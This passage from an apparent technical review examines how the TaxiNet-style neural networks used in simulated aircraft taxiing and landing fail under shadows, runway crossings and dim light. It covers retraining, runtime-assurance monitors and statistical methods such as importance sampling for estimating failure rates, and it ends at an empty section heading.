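The failure at the runway crossing, near 1,450 m, does not depend on the time of day. Fremont and colleagues saw in the images that the crossing hid both the centerline and the edge markings of the runway they were testing, so the failure seems to come from missing visual information. Julian and colleagues' small network showed a milder form of the same weakness in the gaps between the painted dashes.

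The evidence is weaker than for the shadow because it comes from the airport map and the images, not from a run in which only the markings changed. The crossing runway's own markings could instead have made the network steer the wrong way. The scores don't show whether those markings or the missing ones were the cause. The aircraft typically ended up more than 30 m from the centerline. At 5 m/s, an aircraft that starts with its nose 15 degrees off the runway's direction, as is typical in this test program, and doesn't steer would end up nearly 40 m away after 30 seconds. The network may therefore have steered the wrong way or hardly steered. Painting the missing markings across the intersection in the simulator, and removing the other runway's markings in a separate test, would show which explanation is right.

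Chakraborty and Bansal found that the image also lacked information when the aircraft was near a runway edge and pointed away from the center. It showed only a small part of the runway, and the network's estimates were badly wrong. The starting positions and headings that led to failure in their reachability analysis closely matched those with these large errors.

They also tested the side marking that their network mistook for the centerline, using a method much like the shadow experiment. When they covered the marking in the images, a run that had failed succeeded. Here the likely explanation is a spurious correlation. A bright stripe is a good sign of the centerline on most of the runway, so a network that has learned to follow bright stripes will do well until one appears in the wrong place.

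Dim early-morning light removes little information from a simulated image. If every pixel has a tenth of its usual brightness, an image with 256 levels of grey still has about 26, which is plenty to tell white paint from dark asphalt. The more likely cause of the failures is that the network was trained on too few dark images. A tester could check this by brightening the early-morning images before the network receives them. If the failures disappear, the dark images contained the information the network needed. Julian and colleagues' small network has a similar correction built in. A real camera may behave differently, since its images get noisier in low light and the noise can hide faint markings.

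### Heat maps

In the experiments described so far, testers change the scene and observe the result. Other methods look inside the network for the features it responds to. These methods can suggest a cause that no tester had thought of, but most can't confirm one.

The best-known method is the saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied a common version, GradCAM++, to ACT's estimate of the sideways position. It highlighted most of the image, which was little help. GradCAM++ was designed for networks that choose between categories, where it can show which pixels support a label such as "cat". For an estimate in metres, it can only show which pixels make the number larger, and this has no clear connection with whether the number is right.

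Kadron and colleagues counted a position estimate as correct if it was within 1 m of the truth. They then searched 13,885 images for patterns of active and inactive units inside the network that went with correct or incorrect estimates. One pattern of five inactive units matched 1,792 images with correct estimates. A heat map for those units highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centerline, which the network should use to judge the distance.

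They also averaged the heat maps over several images. Averaging over images taken at different times blurred the result, because the same feature appears in different places as the aircraft moves. Averaging over short, unbroken sequences worked better. In one sequence with wrong estimates, the map highlighted a blue line on the ground, which the team suspected of interfering with the estimates. In another, the map highlighted nothing, perhaps because the images contained no feature the network could use.

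These suggestions are useful, but no one has yet tested whether the blue line caused the errors, as the on/off test did for the shadow. Testing this would require removing the line from the images and running them again.

*VeriX* (2022) explains a network's estimate by finding a set of pixels that largely determines it. As long as those pixels stay the same, small changes to all the others are guaranteed not to move the estimate by more than a chosen amount. For a small taxiing network, these pixels lay mainly on the centerline. However, the guarantee only covers brightness changes of up to 5%, and a strong shadow can darken asphalt by far more. The network could therefore appear to depend only on the centerline and still fail when a shadow enters the picture.

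### Rules for recognising a shadow inside the network

A more direct question is whether the network represents the shadow at all. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) describes and re-tests a method for answering it. People first label a set of images with features such as "shadow present" or "centerline absent". The software then runs the images through the network, records the value of each unit in the last few layers, and looks for simple rules that separate images with a feature from those without it. For example, a rule might be that a shadow is present whenever one unit is above 0.7 and another is below 0.3.

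In the original experiment, which used 450 labelled TaxiNet images, a three-condition rule detected shadows. In a test on images not used to make the rule, every image it flagged contained a shadow, and it found 69.2% of the shadows. Other rules did badly. The rule for a runway without skid marks was wrong every time, and the rule for a missing centerline found only 12% of the cases.

The shadow rule shows that information about the shadow reaches the network's last layers, but not that the estimates depend on it. To find out whether they do, an engineer could set the units in the rule to the values they have without a shadow and see whether the estimate improves. TaxiNet's errors were larger on the images with shadows, but this comparison, like the time-of-day plot, may be confounded by other differences between the images.

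Formica and colleagues could not repeat the TaxiNet experiment because the network and images belong to Boeing, so they used handwritten digits and microscope images of lymphomas instead. When a rule indicated that a feature was present, this was correct more than 99% of the time on average, but the rules found only 60% of the cases for the digits and 46% for the lymphomas. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) combined up to ten rules for each feature. This raised the share of cases found by about 26% for digits and 31% for lymphomas, and lowered precision by less than 1%. In both tasks the network chooses a category, so the gain may not carry over to a network that estimates a distance.

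Someone still has to think of a feature before labelling it. If the list for TaxiNet had not included shadows, the method would have found no rule for them. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) reduces the labelling work by using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as a stand-in for the network under study, so an engineer can describe a feature in words. But CLIP may represent the scene differently from the taxiing network. For example, it might distinguish a shadow from wet asphalt when the taxiing network does not.

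### Separating the runway from its appearance

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't require a list of features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, they trained a network to find the corners of a runway in images from two simulators and two satellite image collections. The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. The team then broke down each patch's representation into a combination of a few components from a set of 512 that recur across patches.

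They then classed components that were about equally active in all four sources as content, such as a runway edge, and those that were more active in some sources than in others as style, such as haze or a colour tint. The last step of the network is simple, with about 1,500 parameters, so the team could read off how much weight it gives to each component. Almost all the weight was on content.

This is encouraging, but the sorting can detect only features that differ between the four sources. A misleading feature that is equally common in all of them would count as content. The weights also describe only the last step. Earlier layers might use haze or colour to locate the runway edge, and the result would still look like content.

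*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* partly addresses this problem by looking for small parts of a network, called circuits, and proving that they can do the same job as the whole network. The taxiing network in the paper had only eight image filters, far fewer than a practical system would need. Circuits show which parts of a network matter, but not what those parts respond to.

The method of Valentin and colleagues could be adapted to investigate whether a network's estimates depend on the aircraft's shadow. Instead of four image sources, an engineer could use groups of images from different times of day and sky conditions, with the same starting positions in each. A component that responds to the shadow would be active mainly on clear afternoons, so it would count as style. If the network gave it much weight, the engineer would have good reason to suspect such a dependence and could test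 for it by moving the shadow in the simulator.

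## Retraining the network and limiting where it may operate

Once engineers know why an aircraft strays from the centerline, they can change the network or avoid using it in the conditions where it fails. The diagnosis usually suggests which to try. Retraining on more varied images can help the network handle shadows and dim light, but it can't make markings visible where a runway crossing hides them.

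### Retraining on new images

Fremont and colleagues first tried the simplest repair, which was to train a new network on images from the Scenic program that had produced the failing tests. They sampled new conditions from the program and saved one image from each. They kept the number of images and the training settings the same, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement.

The program varies the starting position and heading widely, so many of the new images showed the runway from positions that a well-steered aircraft rarely reaches. These views may have helped as much as the variety of light. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that their version of TaxiNet was most accurate on the centerline, and they suggest this is because it was trained mainly on images from aircraft following the line.

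Fremont and colleagues trained another network on images from conditions spaced using a Halton sequence. For a third network, they took half of the training images from between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway, around the crossing, and 35% from the first 400 m, where retrained networks also did poorly. They then returned to the network trained on general images, added 20% more images of one kind or another, and trained it for 20 more passes through the data.

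| Training images | Runs meeting the "eventually" requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New general set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New general set, Halton-spaced conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set weighted to the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random general set plus 20% more of the same | 85% | not reported |
| Random general set plus 20% from the learned failure distribution | 82% | not reported |
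| Random general set plus 20% from the crossing | 73% | not reported |

Retraining on general images removed the dependence on time of day under every type of cloud, but it didn't solve the problem at the crossing. Although the network trained on the weighted set rarely left the runway there, it still typically strayed several metres from the centerline, which violates the 1.5 m requirement.

Even the best of these networks failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues called "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system". They proposed more rounds of testing and retraining, larger training sets and a more complex network.

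### Which differences are real

Some of the differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance. If a network passes a share p of n random runs, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.6 percentage points for 82% of 4,000 runs. The difference between 82% and 83% combines the errors of both networks, so its standard error is about 0.85 points. A one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

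The difference in runway exits is too large to be explained by chance. Out of 4,000 runs, 3.9% is 156 exits and 0.6% is 24, a gap of ten standard errors. The increase from 83% to 86% is also probably real, at more than three standard errors, but 0.6% and 0.5% are statistically indistinguishable.

These calculations assume about 4,000 runs for each network, but Fremont and colleagues give that number only for the network trained on random general images. If the others had only 400 runs each, the rise from 83% to 86% could be due to chance, but the fall in runway exits would still be clear.

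The standard error reflects only the variation from the choice of test runs. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same images will steer somewhat differently. Fremont and colleagues report one network per training set. Their runs show that the Halton network leaves the runway less often than the one trained on random samples, but not that the Halton spacing is the reason. Training five networks on each set and comparing the groups would show whether it is.

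### Repairs that cause new failures

The weighted set improved the overall pass rate, but the network did worse than the other two retrained networks outside the two favoured stretches of runway. This is to be expected because the total number of images was fixed, so each of the other stretches had only a quarter of the images it would have had in a general set.

The overall pass rate does not show such a loss. The favoured stretches contain 40% of the test starts. If the pass rate rose by 12 percentage points in those stretches and fell by 3 elsewhere, the overall rate would still rise by 3 points, but the system would be worse for an operator who mostly uses the middle of the runway.

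Adding crossing images to the general set did far more damage, lowering the pass rate from 82% to 73%. Testers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. A nine-point drop is too large to be due to chance, even with only 400 runs per network.

The proportion of crossing images alone does not seem to explain the result. After the addition, a quarter of the images came from a tenth of the runway, 2.5 times its proportional share. The weighted set over-represented the 400 m around the crossing by the same factor, yet it produced the best network. The experiments also differed in their validation images, which are used to measure progress during training but not to train the network. For the weighted network, these came from the general set. In the top-up experiments, the extra images were also added to the validation set, so validation might not have shown that a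 network was getting worse on ordinary runway. This is a guess, which a tester could check by repeating the top-up with general validation images.

Chakraborty and colleagues had more success adding failure images to the small network's original training data. The images came from the computed failure set for one runway, in the morning and at night under clear skies. They had to repeat these images enough to influence the training, while keeping enough ordinary ones that the network didn't lose what it had learned. Retraining shrank the failure set by 20%. On a different runway, the network's average estimation error fell by 10% over 125 random runs, but one part of the failure set grew. The retrained network also failed where another runway joined this one from the right, a situation the added images hadn't covered.

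### Testing a repaired network

After any retraining, the whole test programme has to be run again, including the conditions that caused no trouble before. It helps to run the old and new networks from the same starting conditions and count both the runs that were fixed and the runs that newly fail, because the overall success rate shows only the net change. A rise from 82% to 85% over 4,000 runs could mean 120 fixed runs and no new failures, or 500 fixed runs and 380 new failures.

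Rerunning only the tests that the original network failed can't reveal whether the retrained network now fails tests that the original passed. It can also make a useless repair look effective, because some runs that failed narrowly will pass on a second attempt even if the network hasn't changed.

The test cases also have to be new to the network. If the training set included images from a failed run, the network may have learned those images without learning to handle shadows in general. The safest approach is to draw new test conditions after training.

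Choosing between networks also uses up test cases, because the highest of several scores tends to overstate how good the chosen network is. Suppose a team trains seven networks that would each pass 82% of the time in the long run, and tests each in 4,000 runs. The highest score will average about 82.8%, or about 84.6% with only 400 runs each. Scoring the chosen network on a separate, final set of runs removes this bias.

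Testing the network on fresh samples from the Scenic program used for training still leaves some conditions untested. If the program never varies something, such as the date, neither the training data nor the tests will vary it. A tester should therefore write some of the final tests independently of the training program.

### Setting operating limits

If retraining leaves a failure region, the operator can exclude it from the system's operational design domain (ODD). The crossing is the easiest to exclude because its position on the airport map is fixed, but excluding starts between 1,350 and 1,500 m could at best halve the best retrained network's failure rate. Those starts were 7.5% of the tests, and even if the network failed in all of them, it would still fail in about 7% of the others.

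A limit is useful only if the crew or an instrument can tell when the aircraft reaches it. A limit that rules out strong shadows in the image would address something close to the cause of the afternoon failures, but checking it requires another vision system. The sun's direction relative to the runway is easier to compute, and together with a cloud report it is a better basis for a limit than the time of day.

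A separate limit on each condition can also fit a failure region badly, as with brightness and contrast in NASA's tests. Instead, He and colleagues suggest using the shapes SYSAI fits to its regions as operating bounds.

The operating limits also depend on the taxi speed used in the tests. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* analyses an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots (about 13 m/s) on a wet runway, at dusk, in low visibility and without crosswind. Most of the simulator studies use 5 m/s, less than half that speed. A failure region measured at 5 m/s can't be assumed to apply at 13 m/s, because the faster aircraft rolls further on each wrong estimate.

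### A monitor and something safe to do

Some dangerous conditions, such as an insect landing on the lens, aren't known in advance. A runtime monitor checks for them during operation and triggers a safe response. Runtime assurance combines an untrusted component with such a monitor and a trusted backup. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published rules for using it in unmanned aircraft, as ASTM F3269. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a draft of the second edition in their paper *ASTM F3269*.

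In the draft, the "complex function" is the component that nobody can fully verify, here the neural network. An input manager checks incoming data before the trusted parts use it. A safety monitor checks for misbehaviour and, if it finds any, triggers a switch that hands control to a recovery function, such as braking. The monitor may check the network itself or only the aircraft's behaviour. Developers must build the monitor, switch and recovery function to the assurance level that the network's task would require. If a steering error could be catastrophic, these parts need the most demanding level.

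The draft also requires every condition in which the network is to operate to be covered by a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. For example, a camera-based monitor that loses the centerline at a crossing provides no coverage there, so the aircraft needs another monitor or must avoid the crossing.

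The monitor must act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose an aircraft is heading 10 degrees away from the centerline, takes one second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s² without turning. At 5 m/s, it moves about 2 m further sideways before it stops. If the runway edge is 10 m from the centerline, the monitor must act by the time the aircraft is 8 m from the centerline. At 25 knots, the sideways movement is 9.4 m, so the monitor must act by the time the aircraft is 0.6 m from the centerline.

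Braking cannot enforce Boeing's 1.5 m limit in this example, even at 5 m/s, because an aircraft that starts exactly on the centerline would still end up about 2 m from it. A monitor that applies the brakes can keep an aircraft on the runway, but accurate tracking depends on the network.

### The Collins taxiing demonstration

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a complete system of this kind for taxiing. Collins Aerospace built it in the same DARPA programme that funded TaxiNet. The demonstration used Boeing's "Deep Taxi" platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal.

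The system estimates the aircraft's sideways position in three ways that don't involve the neural network. One monitor adds up the velocities measured by GPS. Another uses conventional edge and pattern detection to find the centerline in an image. A third, inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. It uses GPS by default, switches to the conventional vision monitor if GPS is missing or less accurate, and uses the inertial estimate only if both others are unavailable.

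The order makes sense because small errors accumulate. A sideways error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity puts the position estimate off by 1.5 m after 30 seconds. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts it off by 4.5 m in the same time. The system therefore uses the vision monitor to reset the GPS position from time to time, and starts the inertial estimate from the best available position.

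A contingency manager then issues one of three commands, NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, based on where the aircraft is now and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, to help the system return to normal after a SLOW or HALT.

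Cofer's team tested the system with deliberately badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The tests show that the parts of the system work together against a severe defect. They provide little evidence of how it would handle subtler errors, or of how often it would stop an aircraft when nothing was wrong, because Cofer gives no alarm rates.

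The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code meets them. The proofs cover only the decision logic, so the system will still issue the wrong command if the chosen position estimate is wrong.

Cofer also asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network. A GPS monitor needs much less accuracy to guard the runway edge than it would need to follow the centerline, which counters the related objection that a monitor good enough to supervise the network could steer the aircraft by itself. If GPS readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, about 13% of them will place an aircraft that is exactly on the centerline more than 1.5 m away from it, but almost none will place it 10 m away.

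### Missed alarms and false alarms

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) defines a missed detection as a monitor's failure to notice an imminent safety violation, and a false alarm as a warning when none is imminent. False alarms are tolerable for an elevator door because people can take the stairs, but a false alarm that stops an aircraft on an active runway creates a new hazard.

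If a monitor checks one image per second and wrongly rejects 1% of good images, independently, false alarms will interrupt 26% of 30-second runs. Requiring three rejections in a row nearly eliminates these interruptions, but an aircraft moving at 5 m/s rolls another 10 m between the first rejection and the third.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects images based on the network's internal state. They searched the last layers for patterns associated with position errors above 1 m or heading errors above 5 degrees, and the monitor rejected any image that produced such a pattern. Of 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. To measure accuracy, they sorted the network's estimates into five position zones and three heading zones. Rejecting images raised the share of estimates in the correct position zone from 62.4% to 65.8%, and the share in the correct heading zone from 70% to 76%.

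In the published counts, the monitor rejected only 1,143 of the 3,333 images with a wrong heading zone, missing 66%. It also rejected 840 of the 7,775 images with a correct heading zone, a false-alarm rate of 11%. It missed about three quarters of the position errors. This is a somewhat harsh measure, because an estimate can fall in the wrong zone by a few centimetres and the monitor was meant to detect larger errors.

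When the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. The monitor rejects 17.9% of images, so three rejections in a row would have a probability of 0.6% if the images were independent. But a shadow or dirt on the lens stays in view, so the monitor may well reject the next image too.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a detector to recognise from a camera image when the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. They automatically labelled 240,000 images by whether each came from inside the computed failure set. The images showed three runways in the morning and at night. They then tested the detector on evening images from those runways and two others.

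With an ordinary threshold, the detector missed 2% of the dangerous images on average and classified 94.3% of all images correctly. To reduce the misses, the team set the threshold so that the detector would flag 99.5% of a set of dangerous images it hadn't trained on. It then raised an alarm whenever its estimated probability of failure exceeded about 2%. Misses fell to 0.8% on average, but overall accuracy also fell, to 89.8%.

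This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees the chosen detection rate only if new images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, so the guarantee doesn't cover evening images from unfamiliar airports. At Newark under a clear sky, the detector missed 1.9%, nearly four times the intended 0.5%. At San Francisco it missed only 0.1%, but more than a quarter of all clear-sky images triggered false alarms. Adding images from the test conditions when setting the threshold lowered the average miss rate to 0.5%, but it also caused still more false alarms.

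The system slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for each image the detector flagged. The share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. Some of the remaining failures may have occurred because the braking was so gentle. The system processed 25 images a second, so even continuous alarms would slow the aircraft by only 0.25 m/s each second, and it would need 50 m to stop from 5 m/s.

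### When the monitor fails along with the network

A monitor is least useful when it fails on the same images as the network. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five copies of the taxiing network from different random starting values and treated disagreement between them as a warning. However, all five confidently gave wrong answers for some dangerous positions, and they disagreed for some safe positions near the centre. All five copies had the same gaps in their training data.

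A separately trained detector can have gaps too. One such detector did not predict the failures that yellow lines caused on one of the test runways, because none of its training runways had yellow lines. A monitor with an average miss rate of 2% may miss one dangerous image in 50 everywhere, or it may miss every image of a kind that makes up 2% of the dangerous images in the test set. In the second case, the monitor would give almost no protection at an airport where that kind of image is common.

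Checking whether successive estimates are consistent can reveal some errors. At 5 m/s and a heading error of 10 degrees, the sideways position should change by about 0.87 m each second, so an estimate that suddenly jumps by 3 m is suspect. But a constant position bias, which makes the aircraft settle beside the centerline, passes this check because it shifts every estimate by the same amount.

A landing system can check several measurements against each other within a single image, which TaxiNet's two outputs do not allow. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation, where a receiver tests whether its satellite signals are consistent with a single position. The landing network predicts the locations of several points on the runway, and the software calculates how far they deviate from what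 a single aircraft position would produce. Ordinary images gave the expected spread of deviations, and the check clearly separated them from artificial cases in which the predicted far end of the runway was 184 m out of place. An error that moved all the points to fit another aircraft position would be much harder to detect.

Detecting a lasting bias requires a position source that doesn't depend on the image the network uses. GPS can provide one, but the Collins system also uses its vision monitor to reset the GPS position. If both the network and the vision monitor follow a misleading stripe, a reset could shift the GPS estimate to that stripe, and the monitors would fail to detect the network's error. The risk would be lower if the system accepted a reset only when it was close to the current GPS estimate, and slowed the aircraft when the two differed a lot.

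## Estimating how often the system would fail

Even a retrained network with a monitor will sometimes fail, so an operator needs to know how often. Finding a counterexample doesn't establish the failure rate. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) treats finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks.

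Whether a system can fail is a different question from how often it will. The self-driving truck that Warner and colleagues tested crashed in most adaptive stress testing runs but in none of the random runs, so it can crash but rarely does under the sensor errors that the random runs simulated.

### What the share of failed runs means

The share of failed runs in a directed search mostly reflects how good the search is at finding failures. Random sampling estimates a failure rate, but only for the distribution it samples from. When Fremont and colleagues sampled runs at random, the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of them, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. That standard error doesn't account for how the rate might change at an airport with different traffic or weather.

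Suppose that 60% of the runs starting near the runway crossing left the runway, and 5% of the others did. Because 7.5% of all runs started near the crossing, these invented rates give an overall failure rate of 4.5% + 4.6% = 9.1%, which matches the published figure. With the same network, an operator whose aircraft never start near the crossing would see a failure rate of 5%, and one whose aircraft start there half the time would see 32.5%.

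*SAVER* tested whether a taxiing aircraft has at least a 90% probability of getting within 1 m of the centerline when it starts 5 m away and random noise is added to every pixel of the camera image. The aircraft did not meet this requirement, but the result applies only to that starting position and that kind of noise.

### What a campaign without failures shows

If an improved TaxiNet completes 4,000 random runs without a failure, the upper bound on its probability of failure per run is about 0.00075 at 95% confidence. A network that fails with probability p on each run has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n runs without a failure. For 4,000 runs, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.00075, and less than 5% when p is higher. For any large number n of runs without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

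4,000 runs of 30 seconds each add up to 33 hours of taxiing. The bound is therefore 3/33, or about 0.09 failures per hour, so the system could still fail as often as once every 11 hours.

Aviation rules set much lower limits for dangerous failures. To show a rate below one failure per 10 million hours by plain sampling, a tester needs about 30 million hours without a failure. One computer running the simulator in real time would need about 3,400 years to do this. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. If the team retrains the network after that failure, it has to start counting again because the system has changed.

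These bounds assume that the runs are independent and come from the right distribution. Runs can easily fail to be independent. If the campaign takes eight days and the tester changes the simulated date only once a day, the runs cover only eight dates. For a failure that depends on the height of the sun, the campaign is then closer to eight trials than 4,000. Eight trials without a failure only show that the network fails on fewer than about 31% of dates.

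The hourly figure also assumes that an hour of taxiing is like 120 separate 30-second runs. The figure may be too high, because many test runs start far off the line, where an aircraft in service would rarely be, or too low, because an error that takes a minute to push the aircraft off course wouldn't show up in so short a run.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester run more of the dangerous cases and still estimate the failure rate in operation. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in operation and q(x) its probability in the tests. Let f(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. For n runs, the estimate is

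P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × the sum over all runs of f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The weight p(x)/q(x) corrects for testing some conditions more often than they occur. Suppose 1% of taxi runs in operation start at a runway crossing, but the tester runs 1,000 simulations and starts half of them there.

| Start | Share in operation, p | Share in tests, q | Weight, p/q | Failures in 500 runs | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
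| At the crossing | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated failure probability is 0.2%, although 10% of the tests failed. The standard error is about 0.02 percentage points. Plain sampling would need about 55,000 runs to be as precise.

This precision is misleading if the tests have missed another failure region. Suppose the system also fails in 0.3% of runs that start elsewhere, making the true failure probability about 0.5%. The 500 tests that start elsewhere would have a 22% chance of all passing, and the tester would then report 0.2% with the same small standard error. If only 50 of the 1,000 tests started elsewhere, the chance of missing these failures would rise to 86%.

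The 500 runs from elsewhere had no failures, but by the bound for a clean campaign, the failure rate there could still be as high as about 0.6%. The overall rate could then be as high as 0.8%, four times the estimate. A single failure elsewhere would have almost doubled the estimate, because it would have carried a weight of 1.98.

A tester who estimated the failure rate using the distribution that Fremont and colleagues learned with the cross-entropy method would face an extreme form of this problem. The distribution gave about 1% of its probability to seven bins that contain 70% of the original starts, so a run starting in those bins would have a weight of about 70. A run starting near the crossing, between 1,400 and 1,600 m, would have a weight of about 0.13. One failure in the seven bins would therefore count as much as about 550 failures near the crossing.

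Some searches, such as an optimiser that always tests the most promising condition, don't sample from a distribution, so they have no q with which to weight the failures they find.

### Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector

Moss and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the weights to a response model instead of to the tests. Their method, Bayesian safety validation, fits this model, a Gaussian process, to the pass or fail results of finished runs. In each round it chooses three new tests: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside a predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in operation, but for the first two this preference weakens as the search goes on.

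After the last round, the software lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the test conditions and uses the model to predict which points fail. The estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (the sum of p(x) over the points predicted to fail) / (the sum of p(x) over all points)

The 250,000 predictions take little time because none of them needs a simulation.

Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in X-Plane. In their model of normal operation, the angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A failure is an image in which the network misses the runway.

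Of 999 simulations, 571 (57%) failed. The estimated failure probability in operation was 0.0058, about a hundredth of that rate. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 runs, and the resulting estimate would have had a standard error of about 40% of its value. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 17,000 runs, while the Bayesian estimate settled after just over 400.

A stable estimate can still be wrong, and this one can't be checked directly because nobody knows the detector's true failure probability. The evidence that the method is accurate comes from three mathematical test problems with known answers, where its estimates were within 1% of the truth after 999 runs. On one of these problems, plain sampling produced no estimate from about 250,000 runs.

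Moss and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using a problem with two separate failure regions and 90 runs per search. When the search only sampled predicted failure regions, 71% of its runs failed, but its estimate of how often failures occur was off by 22%, so a search can find many failures and still estimate their frequency poorly. When it only explored uncertain conditions, 4% of its runs failed and its estimate was off by 4%. Refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94%, because the search concentrated on one region. Combining all three gave the smallest error, 3.6%.

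The figure of 0.0058 is a probability per image. It isn't the probability of a bad landing or a rate per hour, because each approach contains many images. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions. For example, if the detector failed only on approaches steeper than 4.4 degrees, it would fail on 0.26% of approaches when the standard deviation of the approach angle was 0.5 degrees, and on 0.98%, nearly four times as many, when it was 0.6 degrees.

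The method would also need changes for TaxiNet's six test conditions. A grid with 500 values for each condition would have about 1.6 × 10^16 points, so the software would have to sample the response model instead. It could also miss a failure region more easily because six conditions create a larger space to search.

### Rare-event methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods are designed to find a better test distribution while still covering separate failure regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the usual cross-entropy estimate becomes less stable when there are several regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of test distributions whose parts can cover different regions. Its estimates were accurate in numerical examples with probabilities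 from one in 100 down to one in 100,000.

Aircraft failures must be much rarer than the events in that range. One failure in 10 million hours is about one in 1.2 billion 30-second runs, which is 12,000 times rarer than the rarest event in those examples.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) addresses simulators that take a lot of computation to run. It uses a response model that takes much less computation to help choose q. This is safer than estimating the failure probability directly from the response model. As long as the real simulator is used to determine which runs fail, and q covers every failure region, errors in the response model make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

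*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs, whereas an ordinary standard error is reliable only when there are enough runs. The guaranteed bound can be far above the estimate. In the crossing example, the estimated failure probability is 0.2%, but a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality would only guarantee, at 95% confidence, that it is below about 8%, because the bound must allow for unseen failures with a weight of 1.98. Tighter inequalities exist, but they can't make up for regions that the tests never cover.

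### From measured errors to the chance of leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated TaxiNet's failure probability without simulating whole runs. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured errors and combined it with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance of reaching a failure within a given number of steps. The calculation took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

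The table of errors is a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gave each estimate for each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues built theirs from 11,108 images, using the five position zones and three heading zones. The system fails if the aircraft goes more than 8 m from the centerline, which takes it off the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees away from the centerline.

The shortest way off the taxiway takes three moves, and the published counts are enough to work out its probability by hand. The aircraft starts on the centerline, pointing straight ahead. The network mistakes a straight heading for a leftward one in 30% of images, and the controller responds by turning right. After including the position errors, there is a 26.6% chance that the first move takes the aircraft one zone to the right, pointing right. From there it has a 19.9% chance of moving another zone to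 the right, and then a 17.2% chance of leaving the taxiway. The probability of all three moves is

0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091

or about 0.9%. The equivalent path to the left adds less than 0.01 percentage points. With the monitor that rejects suspicious images, the same calculation gives about 0.4%.

Small samples make some of these probabilities uncertain. The network never mistook a leftward heading for a rightward one in 2,101 images, so this error has a probability of zero in the model. By the 3/n rule, the true probability could be as high as 0.14%. For an aircraft left of the line and pointing left, that would raise the chance of turning past the 35-degree limit on the next move from about 0.004% to 0.09%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but left out transitions that never occurred in the data. They could calculate these intervals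 only for very short runs, because the calculations for longer runs exceeded their two-hour limit.

Another difficulty is that each zone covers a range of positions. If the network is less accurate near the edge of a zone, the average for the zone is wrong for an aircraft that stays near the edge. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each single probability with an interval that allows for limited data and variation within a zone. In a simulated car-braking system, the paper's models were conservative in practice, unlike simpler ones.

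Intervals don't help if the images come from the wrong environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives both an upper bound on the chance of failure if the model is valid and the probability, based on new data, that the model is valid in the new environment. The paper tests this approach on a simulated car climbing a hill and on an artificial navigation task, both much simpler than taxiing.

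### When an error lasts for many images

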